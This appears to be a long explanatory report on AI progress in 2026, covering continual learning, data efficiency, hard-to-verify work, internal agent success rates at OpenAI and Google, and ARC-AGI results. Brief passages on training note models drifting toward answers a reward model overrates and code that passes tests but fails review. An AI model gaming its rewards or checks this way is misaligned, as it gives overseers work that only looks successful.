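The same team also tested a more job-like task in an email program, where each step depended on the results of earlier ones. A larger Qwen model that kept a playbook of lessons from previous attempts completed 46.5% of three-step sequences, compared with 32.4% without the playbook. Success fell close to zero on ten-step sequences.

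In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model examined its failures on mathematics problems and found an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of space. Weakening this pattern raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 new problems. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see the work as a turning point. He notes that the researchers also gave the model a broken version to repair, and that such repairs worked better in larger models. The mathematics result is impressive, but the edit corrected a tendency the model already had, whereas a salesperson learning what a customer likes has to keep adding new knowledge.

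### What the laboratories said

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two.

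These were forecasts and plans. An anonymous online rumour went further, but one participant in a forum discussion of it, *continual learning achieved*, guessed that companies had made some progress without solving the problem. On October 27, Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presented the Sleep method to a wider audience, still described deployed models as largely static. Less than a month remains for Douglas's prediction to come true.

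Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He points to the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method that keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network. Researchers developed it for a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

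### Learning from little

People also learn from far less data than models do. LeCun's favourite example, used in his 2022 paper on world models, is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, or about 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour.

| | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | At most about 100 million words by age 13 | About 27 trillion words for Qwen3 | 270,000 |
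| Driving | 600 miles of practice | 20 million miles on public roads for Waymo by early 2020 | 33,000 |

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words. The figure for children comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on a child-sized amount of text. Waymo reached 20 million miles months before it opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix.

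Both ratios compare different achievements. Qwen3 handles over 100 languages and has absorbed far more facts than any 13-year-old. In the 2023 BabyLM contest, the winning models trained on no more than 100 million words but scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions, so much of the extra text seems to go toward breadth of knowledge. New drivers are not very good. American teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, while Waymo's cars now crash less than people do. British learners who pass their test have typically had about 67 hours of lessons and practice. Using that figure would cut the driving ratio to about 10,000, which is still an enormous gap.

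A common objection is that the teenager's 20 hours are only a brief final stage of training. By 17, a person has been awake for about 90,000 hours and has learned to judge speed, recognize objects and guess what other people will do. Before that, evolution shaped eyes and brains over hundreds of millions of years.

LeCun also thinks the teenager learns quickly because of a model of the world built up during childhood, and he wants machines to acquire one too. It would therefore be fairer to compare the teenager's driving practice with the new data a machine needs after its general training. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's team trained on more than a million hours of video, needed under 62 hours of robot recordings to start moving objects around a table. That is only about three times the teenager's 20 hours, though the task was much easier than driving and the general training was more than ten times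 as long as a childhood.

Evolution is harder to count as training data. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so it can hold at most 750 million bytes, while the weights of Qwen3-8B take up about 16 billion. The genome can't contain anything like a model's detailed knowledge, and cars are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for driving specifically. But the genome could contain a very good way of learning, which LeCun thinks current models lack. Amodei places a model's training somewhere between evolution and human learning. On his view, the teenager's 20 hours of learning to drive correspond to what a trained model picks up from its context window, where a few examples can be enough. But the leading models still failed about three-quarters of the tasks on CL-bench, which tests learning from context.

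### Whether either gap has to close

Patel argues that workers become valuable by improving at their jobs. His video editors spend months learning his and his audience's tastes. He told Amodei that a model is perhaps a seven out of ten at picking clips from a transcript, but that he can't help it improve as he would an employee.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job contains many such small tasks, so building a separate training programme for each one would cost more than it saved.

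Amodei's main counterexample is software. Some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code, and he rarely hears the complaint that Claude hasn't spent a year at the company. Claude reads the code at the start of a task and picks up much of what a new employee would take months to learn. Amodei admits that this learning is a little weaker and shorter-lived than a person's, but he thinks that, combined with broad training, it may be enough for most valuable work. Patel objects that programmers are unusual in having a written record of nearly everything they have built.

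Longer context windows could extend Amodei's approach to other jobs, and he considers lengthening them an engineering problem. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would hear about nine million words in six months of work. That is roughly 12 million tokens, or 12 times the largest windows in common use. But a video editor also learns from pictures and from trying things out, and a transcript would leave out most of that.

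Copying also makes slow learning more practical. If a billion people each practise driving for 20 hours, they spend 20 billion hours in total. Waymo's 20 million miles took less than 700,000 hours at 30 miles an hour, and every new car starts with what was learned from them. A machine can need thousands of times as much practice as a person and still require less practice overall, provided that many copies do the same job.

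Patel's macrophage example does not meet that condition. If 1,000 laboratories can share a $20,000 training programme, each pays $20. But if the programme works only for one laboratory's slides, that laboratory pays the full amount, and a person who learns the difference in an afternoon is a better choice. Data can also be scarce even when many copies would benefit, as with household robots. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of a typical job is the same everywhere, which neither Patel nor Amodei has measured.

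The answer also depends on the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks models could transform the world without continual learning, and he may be right. But a typical adult can take up an unfamiliar desk job and be noticeably better at it after six months. A model that can't do this doesn't meet the adult threshold, even if its training already covers most of the jobs people want done.

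## Judgement and real work without an automatic check

An employee gets better at a desk job partly by finding out what worked. Someone who writes price quotes for chairs can learn within minutes whether the totals add up, but it takes a week or two to find out whether the customer accepts the quote. It may take years to learn whether a generous discount was wise, and even then two managers may disagree.

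Models also learn from results, but they do so in training, before release, and they need an enormous number of them. This favours verifiable tasks, whose results a person or program can check quickly and accurately, such as proving a theorem or writing a program that has good tests. In a price quote, it is easy to check the sums but hard to check whether the discount was wise.

### How a check becomes a reward

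In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program or person gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then changes the model's weights so that the choices in the better attempts become more likely. One common version compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts

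Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for the two right attempts and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely, although nobody has shown the model how to solve the problem. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore look for problems that a model can solve some of the time.

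Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code because a computer can check millions of answers easily and almost always correctly. Newsroom America credits it with much of the progress in both fields. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Disagreement about quality makes the reward less accurate. Suppose reviewers compare two sales letters, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of picking the better one. If training relied on a single reviewer, it would reward the worse letter two times out of five. A panel would need about 40 reviewers for the majority to be right 90% of the time, assuming they made their mistakes independently. If they all favor confident prose, the model will learn to write that way however large the panel is.

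Delayed feedback is a separate problem. Suppose a program takes a minute to test and a research direction takes a year to show whether it works. In that year, a model could complete about half a million rounds of writing code and learning from the result, but only one round of choosing a direction. A thousand copies could try a thousand directions at once, but all the results would arrive at the end of the year.

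Even a quick and accurate check may cover only part of what people want. Lean could confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had known since 1859 what statement needed proving, but it can't check whether a new conjecture is worth working on.

Developers can still train models on tasks without an automatic check. They can pay experts to write a list of requirements for each answer, or train a second model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward. But the second model makes mistakes, and the model being trained tends to drift towards answers that the second model overrates.

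### METR's judgement tasks

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November 2026 update useful, but the models had improved at designing them. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard. On that reading, the models got a lot better in a year but still produced nothing that their judges wanted to use.

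A standard set by METR's staff is also different from a human baseline. Researchers throw out many of their own ideas, so some human designs would presumably fail to meet the standard too. The most informative comparison would have the staff rate a mix of human and model designs without knowing which were which.

In METR's other judgement task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task matches the description of Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a benchmark that METR (2026) had already used in September to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) explains in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, collected more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety for LMCA. Experts scored each argument, and a model does better the closer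 its scores are to theirs.

LMCA has no answer key apart from the experts' opinions, but a model could still do better than the experts if they each made different mistakes. Suppose half of the variation in their scores reflects the quality of the arguments and the other half reflects personal quirks. Any two experts' scores would then have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement. A flawless judge's scores would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each expert's, because only the expert's scores would be affected by quirks. But if all the experts overrate the same kind of argument, a model has to overrate it too to get a top score.

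LMCA also tests only whether a model can recognize a good argument. Coming up with one may be harder, just as most people can recognize a good joke but can't write one. METR's design task is closer to real research in this respect, because the model has to produce something.

Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. One likely reason is the cost of expert time. A computer can score thousands of programs overnight, but an expert has to read every evaluation design, and experts' standards may shift from one year to the next. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, welcomed METR's move to more creative tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

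### Delegated work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies also have evidence from the real work their own researchers give agents all day. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) described how the company estimated agents' success on these tasks. An AI agent classified each task as a success or failure when it could determine the outcome. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes.

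Leaving those tasks out could change the result a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 30 have an uncertain outcome, and the agents succeed at 46% of the other 70, or about 32 tasks. The success rate across all 100 could be anything from 32%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. The uncertain tasks are probably also the ones that depend most on judgement, so the published figures cover the more checkable part of the work.

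OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the agents' success rate without human help on tasks of two to four hours at 46%, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers had delegated these tasks. People tend to delegate what they think an agent can do, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length would probably be lower. But the improvement since March may be larger than it looks, because researchers also delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents.

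Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, in which they watch a model being trained and look for problems. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

The likely explanation for this result is that the coding tasks were harder, even though they were easier to check. Programmers can test inference code automatically for speed and correct output, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgement. But the coding tasks may have required changes to a large system with many connected parts, and most training runs may have had nothing wrong with them. Checkability affects how easily developers can train a skill, but the difficulty of the task also matters.

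In the six months before OpenAI's September report, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. This may be because agents are bad at planning, or because researchers want to keep doing it themselves.

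People are also closely involved in coding at Google. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A programmer who adds one sentence of guidance has steered the change, even if the agent would have managed without it, so the 88% is not a failure rate. It is also hard to compare with OpenAI's 46%, because Google counted changes of every size.

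### Naam's calculation

Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of models' 80% horizons with internal figures at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compared the internal figures with the estimated 80% horizon of the leading models of September 1, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

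An 80% horizon of twelve minutes is surprisingly short for agents that complete 46% of tasks of two to four hours. Their 50% horizon should be a little under three hours. If they were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, their 80% horizon would be nearly an hour. They must therefore be failing at many short tasks as well.

One objection that Naam addresses is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a file that it has no permission to open, or to find an improvement that doesn't exist. The agent then fails however capable it is. Even a modest share of such tasks has a large effect on an 80% horizon, as the table shows for agents with a constant chance of failure:

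| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success needed on the rest | 80% horizon compared with no impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 53% |
| 15% | 94% | 27% |
| 19% | 99% | 6% |
| 20% | 100% | Zero |

If 19% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that alone would make the agents' horizon look 18 times too short. Few tasks in METR's suite are impossible, since people have completed most of them. This is therefore a serious objection to the headline ratios.

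Impossible tasks explain much less of the gap at a success rate of 50%. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon would shrink by only about a quarter. METR estimates that recent models have a horizon of about 40 hours, and agents with that horizon should complete around 95% of three-hour tasks. Impossible tasks would bring that down to 46% only if they made up about half of everything the researchers delegated. That seems unlikely, so a large gap probably remains, though it may be closer to tenfold than to a hundredfold.

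Another objection is that the conversion from Epoch Capabilities Index scores to time horizons may be wrong for recent models. To explain a ratio of 33, or about five doublings, the conversion would have to be off by a year and a half of progress at METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam couldn't check this directly, and criticizes Anthropic for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI. Public tests show little sign of such a lead. On SimpleBench, the best Anthropic and OpenAI models were a tenth of a point apart in September. When Epoch AI gave six leading models its staff's work, none met the standard for an employee. A lead of five doublings should show up in at least one of these tests. Still, Anthropic could have better models in house than the ones it sells.

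None of these comparisons includes a human baseline. Human researchers also fail at tasks, run over time and abandon ideas that don't work. If a skilled researcher with no background in a project finished only 60% of its three-hour tasks within three hours, the agents' 46% would be a fairly good result.

Progress on OpenAI's tasks has been fast, though probably slower than METR's trend. Success on tasks of about three hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and November, which means the 50% horizon doubled or tripled, depending on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At METR's doubling time, it would have more than quadrupled.

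### Tests of paid work

Outside researchers have studied whether people would use what agents produce. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. People had already done these tasks, so METR could run their tests on the agent's code. It also checked whether the project could use the code as it was.

Even when the agent's code worked and passed the automatic check, it often wasn't good enough to pass review. METR found problems with formatting, general quality and how thoroughly the agent had tested its own work. Missing background knowledge probably doesn't explain these problems, because the projects hold their discussions in public and METR had read every task description to make sure it was clear.

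METR warns that the study was too small for its exact numbers to mean much, and the model is now nearly two years old. The problem the study illustrates is still relevant to training, because rewarding a model only for passing tests doesn't train it to write code that the next programmer can read.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken about 29 hours on average. Evaluators compared each AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

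In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. This is a baseline for comparison, and we can infer little from it about the models of late 2026. Poor judgement caused only some of the failures. Some agents handed in corrupt or unfinished files, which a program could easily have detected. These failures should be much easier to train away than a weak sense of what makes a building attractive.

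Both tests separate the agents from the people who wanted the work done. The freelancers could ask their clients what they meant and show them a draft, while the agents worked from a fixed set of instructions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. The Remote Labor Index drops the requirement that tasks be easy to verify, but its tasks are still mostly well-defined and self-contained.

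### The gap between practice and reality

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) asks why AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales. Lee explains this with a concept from robotics, the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between a simulation and the world a robot has to work in.

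The gap is small for walking. The robot maker Figure trained a simulated robot to walk by rewarding movements that got it around, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours. A real robot running the trained model then walked without any adjustments. The gap is much larger for hammering a nail, where a simulated hand in a 2017 experiment learned purely by trial and error and ended up gripping the hammer awkwardly.

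Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explains the difference by saying that "the floor doesn't do anything." A hammer moves in the hand, so a simulation has to get all the forces and friction right. If it is slightly off, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulation. Ropes and half-full glasses of wine are harder to simulate than hammers, and people are harder still.

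Lee thinks mathematics and code are like walking. A programming language has exact rules, so a program that works in training will work elsewhere. The board game Go also has exact rules, so DeepMind's AlphaZero could become superhuman at it by playing millions of games against itself. But almost every office job involves other people, and nobody knows how to simulate a client or a judge accurately, so companies have to pay people to produce examples or release an imperfect product and let it learn from use. Both are slow and expensive, so Lee doesn't expect the massive disruption of other professions that many people forecast for 2027 or 2028.

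This is a different explanation from the lack of an automatic check. Anyone can see whether a nail is in the wood, but that doesn't make hammering easy to practise on a computer. Some tasks lack one of these conditions, and some lack both:

| Task | Quick and accurate check | Realistic practice on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Hammering a nail | Yes | No |
| Getting a customer to sign an order | Yes | No |
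| Judging a philosophical argument | No | Yes |
| Keeping a customer's trust for ten years | No | No |

Developers may be able to get around part of Lee's problem by having language models simulate the people. The benchmark τ-bench already uses a simulated customer, and an agent could practise on millions of simulated customers. The risk, as with the hammer, is that an agent that learns to negotiate with a model may discover arguments that work on models but annoy people.

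Having models learn on the job in offices costs AI companies far less than sending out clumsy robots to learn, because huge numbers of people already use the models at work. The companies would still have to work out from users' conversations whether the advice was good, and users often don't find out until much later.

### Todd's case that softer skills are only a few years behind

Todd thinks the argument about verifiable tasks confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. In Todd's view, AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, but is improving at them too.

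| Skill | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual reasoning | Agreement with experts on LMCA | Steady improvement over three years; on trend to match experts in the first half of 2028 |
| Research taste | Results from experiments that a model designs, for a given amount of computing | Faster improvement since about the start of 2026 |
| Legal work | Share of realistic tasks completed in Harvey LAB, a benchmark from a legal AI company | From none for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 to about 16% for GPT-6.2 in November |

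Todd also points to demand. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and books that are more than a quarter AI-generated now earn about 10% of book revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called most AI output "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later, he said agents were doing financial work in hours or days that had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months.

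Todd gives two reasons to expect this to continue. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to verify, but take longer. Models also apply some of what they learn on verifiable tasks to other tasks. Todd admits that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but expects that four more years of current trends would probably make AI superhuman at many tasks that are hard to verify.

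There is good evidence that AI is also progressing outside mathematics and code. On METR's design task, models went from clearly below the bar to about level with it in a year. On a set of difficult legal tasks, they went from completing none to completing 16% in eight months. That is fast, although a law firm couldn't rely on a system that fails at the other 84%.

However, the skills on Todd's list are a biased sample. Researchers can chart progress on a skill only after they have found a way to score it, and a score that works for a benchmark can usually serve as a reward in training. Skills that nobody can score don't appear in any chart, so a search for skills that aren't improving will probably find none, even if some exist.

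The measure of research taste, for example, has models design experiments to improve a known result, such as how well a model does a specific task after extra training. A computer can then calculate the improvement. This skill is useful, but the measure doesn't test whether models can judge which results are worth pursuing. METR's staff had to make that kind of judgement when they rated the evaluation designs, and they found nothing they could use.

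Sales figures are weaker evidence. They show that people will pay for work AI helped produce, but a human author may have chosen the subject, thrown out the bad chapters and rewritten the ending. Law firms may likewise be buying AI to search documents while their lawyers still advise clients.

Lee and Todd disagree less about the present than it may seem. Lee's argument concerns work in which other people react to what the model does, and Todd's charts contain very little of that. LMCA and the test of research taste need only a computer, and benchmark tasks in law come with a fixed set of documents, so models can practise all of these without a simulated person.

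Todd also expects that a more efficient learning algorithm could speed up progress dramatically, perhaps within a year, because finding one is probably itself a verifiable task. This is partly right, since researchers can measure how many examples an algorithm needs to learn chess or algebra. But to know whether it also learns tact or good judgement from fewer examples, they would first need a way to measure those qualities.

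The two views imply different outcomes for 2028, when Todd's trend line reaches expert level on LMCA. If Todd is right, agents should by then also be approaching human level in jobs such as sales and management. If Lee is right, agents could judge a philosophical argument as well as a philosopher and still lose a customer such as Dalton School.

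## Whether the remaining problems are running out

We can check the hills argument before 2028 because one group of researchers has built a new test each time models caught up with its old one. If hidden problems are plentiful, each new test should expose a weakness the last one missed. If the problems are running out, models should master each new test sooner than the one before.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

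François Chollet released the first version of ARC-AGI in November 2019. He thought most benchmarks rewarded stored knowledge, and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. In each puzzle, a solver sees three to five pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be correct. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which red lines act as mirrors and the solver has to draw cyan diamonds symmetrically around them. Solving it takes some counting, some geometry and the idea of an object, but no specialist knowledge.

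Language models made almost no progress on the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

By then it was clear that most of the test's puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and that a program with enough computing power could search through possible rules until one fitted. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder to find by searching. A puzzle may have several steps that each depend on the last, symbols that get their meaning from the examples, or a rule that changes with its surroundings. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of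 0% for plain language models and single-digit percentages for reasoning systems, while at least two people had solved each puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the agent gets no instructions, rules or stated goals. Earlier versions gave it all the information it needed, but here it has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Its score also depends on how few actions it takes. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026).

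| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (early version) | 87.5% | – | – |
| May 2025 | o3 | – | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% | – |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
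| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The 3% comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, and most of the scores since July come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's 70.3% for GPT-6.2 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The two setups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6.2 can evidently work out the games, so poor note-taking must account for most of the 30 points it loses on the standard setup. This is a version of the memory problem that already limits models at work. The July scores presumably come from the standard setup, so the jump from 30% to 99.9% in six weeks overstates how much the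 models themselves improved.

The claim that "humans can solve 100%" means that at least one person solved each task, not that a typical person would solve them all. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average test-taker scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2. By that measure, the best models had passed a typical adult by February 2026.

ARC-AGI fits the hills argument well up to the middle of 2025. One model scored 87.5% on one test, but the version later released scored 3% on the next, which looked just as easy to people. ARC-AGI-3 fits the argument less well. Its designers expected AI to need many more actions than people do, even once it could finish the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this did not happen. On 96% of levels, Astra in the adapted setup used fewer actions than the median for people who completed the level. The foundation had tested about 500 members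 of the public to get these medians.

ARC Prize plans to release a new version every year up to the fifth, according to TBPN Digest. A fourth version will be weak evidence for the hills argument, because its designers promised it before they knew what models would still be unable to do. The tasks they choose will be stronger evidence. ARC Prize is considering how to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and open-ended innovation. The series began with tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, but most people can't invent a new technology either. If the designers test these abilities, it would suggest they are running out of simple puzzles that only people can solve.

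### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

ARC-AGI is one series from one group. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks. They measure saturation with an index from 0 to 1:

saturation = e^(−R²)

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%. The index is 0.98 if the test has 100 questions, where a two-point gap could easily be luck, and 0.82 if it has 10,000. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or above as high.

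Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four benchmarks did so. Tests written by experts lasted longer than tests written by online workers. Larger tests also lasted longer, but this partly follows from the formula, because more questions make the standard error smaller.

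These figures show that new tests quickly stop being informative, but not that models have solved half of the problems, because five models that all score 20% also produce a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is often hard to tell from true saturation. They listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had not yet saturated. By November, ten entries on the foundation's results page shared a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which puts the index at exactly 1.

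### How an endless series can end

An endless supply of problems doesn't have to take forever. If the first takes eight years, the next four, the next two and so on, the running total is 8, 12, 14, 15 and 15.5 years, and it never passes 16. When each problem takes a fixed fraction r of the time the last one took, and the first takes T years, the total is:

total time = T / (1 − r)

Suppose the first problem takes 8 years to solve, and each solution reveals another problem that takes r times as long as the one before. The total is 16 years if r is 0.5 and 80 years if r is 0.9. If r is 1, every problem takes as long as the last and the work never ends.

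The series of problems will end only if the time needed to solve each one keeps shrinking fast enough. Suppose the first problem takes eight years, the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Researchers would need about 41 years for 100 problems and 60 years for 1,000, and the total would keep growing without limit even though each problem took less time than the last.

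The second premise of the hills argument, that every solution exposes another problem, could stay true forever and human-level AI could still arrive by a fixed date. People who infer a long wait from an unlimited number of problems ignore how long each one takes to solve.

Models have reached high scores faster on each new version of the ARC-AGI test, but these times are obviously flawed as a forecast of when the series will end. The first score of about 85% came 61 months after launch for the first version, 11 months for the second and five for the third. If the times kept halving from there, models would need only five more months for all future versions together. They would finish by about February 2027, a month before ARC-AGI-4 is due if the foundation keeps to its yearly schedule.

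The five-month figure holds only for the adapted setup. On the standard setup, no model has reached 85% after more than eight months. Claude Fable 5.2 comes closest with 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The times would then be 61 months, 11 months and more than eight months, which could be the start of a series that levels off, but three numbers are too few to tell which pattern is right.

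The other problem is that AI companies choose their targets. For its first years ARC-AGI-1 was an obscure test with little prize money, and most laboratories ignored it, so its 61 months include a long period in which few people were trying. By 2025 a high score was worth announcing at a product launch, and companies spent heavily to get one. Chollet described their method to *Fast Company* as "preemptive brute forcing", meaning they try to guess every possible task in advance and train on it. He expected the same to happen to ARC-AGI-3, at greater expense, according to the interview as quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. Vahdati and colleagues found that the winners of the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

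If problems are being solved faster because they get more attention, we can't infer much about problems that get less attention or that money can't speed up as much. Nearly 20 years after the 2007 contest, driverless cars still can't handle freeway construction zones. Scores on CL-bench, the test of learning from context, barely rose between February and September. Household robots still fail at most long chores. Researchers are working on all these problems at once, so the wait for human-level ability depends on whichever takes longest to solve. The evidence that the remaining problems are running out comes mostly from puzzles, mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer.

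### The record of predictions

Past predictions are another way to check whether the remaining problems are running out. Some of the best-known claims about what machines could not do come from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, an interview with the astrophysicist Piet Hut in the *New York Times*, *The New Division of Labor* by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, and a podcast interview with LeCun. Bengio's refusal to expect human-level AI soon is another such prediction.

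| Date | Source | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Hofstadter | A program that could beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence | Wrong. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| 1997 | Hut | Computers might need a hundred years to beat people at Go | Wrong. It took 19 years to beat a top professional |
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane | It was hard to imagine finding the rules for turning left across traffic | Wrong about cars, though they learned from data instead of written rules |
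| 2018 | Bengio | Human-level AI would not come in the next few years | Right |
| 2022 | LeCun | Even "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object moves with the table it sits on | Wrong. Chatbots answered correctly by 2023 |

Claims that human-level AI was near have an equally long history. Herbert Simon made the most famous one in 1960. *Life* magazine attributed another to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who later disputed the quotation. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Dario Amodei also made such claims.

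| Date | Source | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Simon | Machines would do any human work within 20 years | Wrong |
| 1970 | Minsky (disputed) | A machine would have an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years | Wrong |
| 1993 | Vinge | People would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | Wrong |
| 2023 | Amodei | In two or three years, an hour's talk with a model might be like talking to a well-educated person | Roughly right, but only about conversation |
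| 2024 | Musk | AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years | Wrong |

Four of the five sceptical claims failed, and so did four of the five optimistic ones. The sceptics were wrong about particular tasks, usually because a machine did the task without the wider ability they thought it needed, while the optimists were wrong about the whole range of human ability. We would expect this if the hills argument is right, because problems are solved sooner than people think but there are also more of them than people think. Bengio's and Amodei's claims held up partly because Bengio promised little and Amodei limited his claim to conversation.

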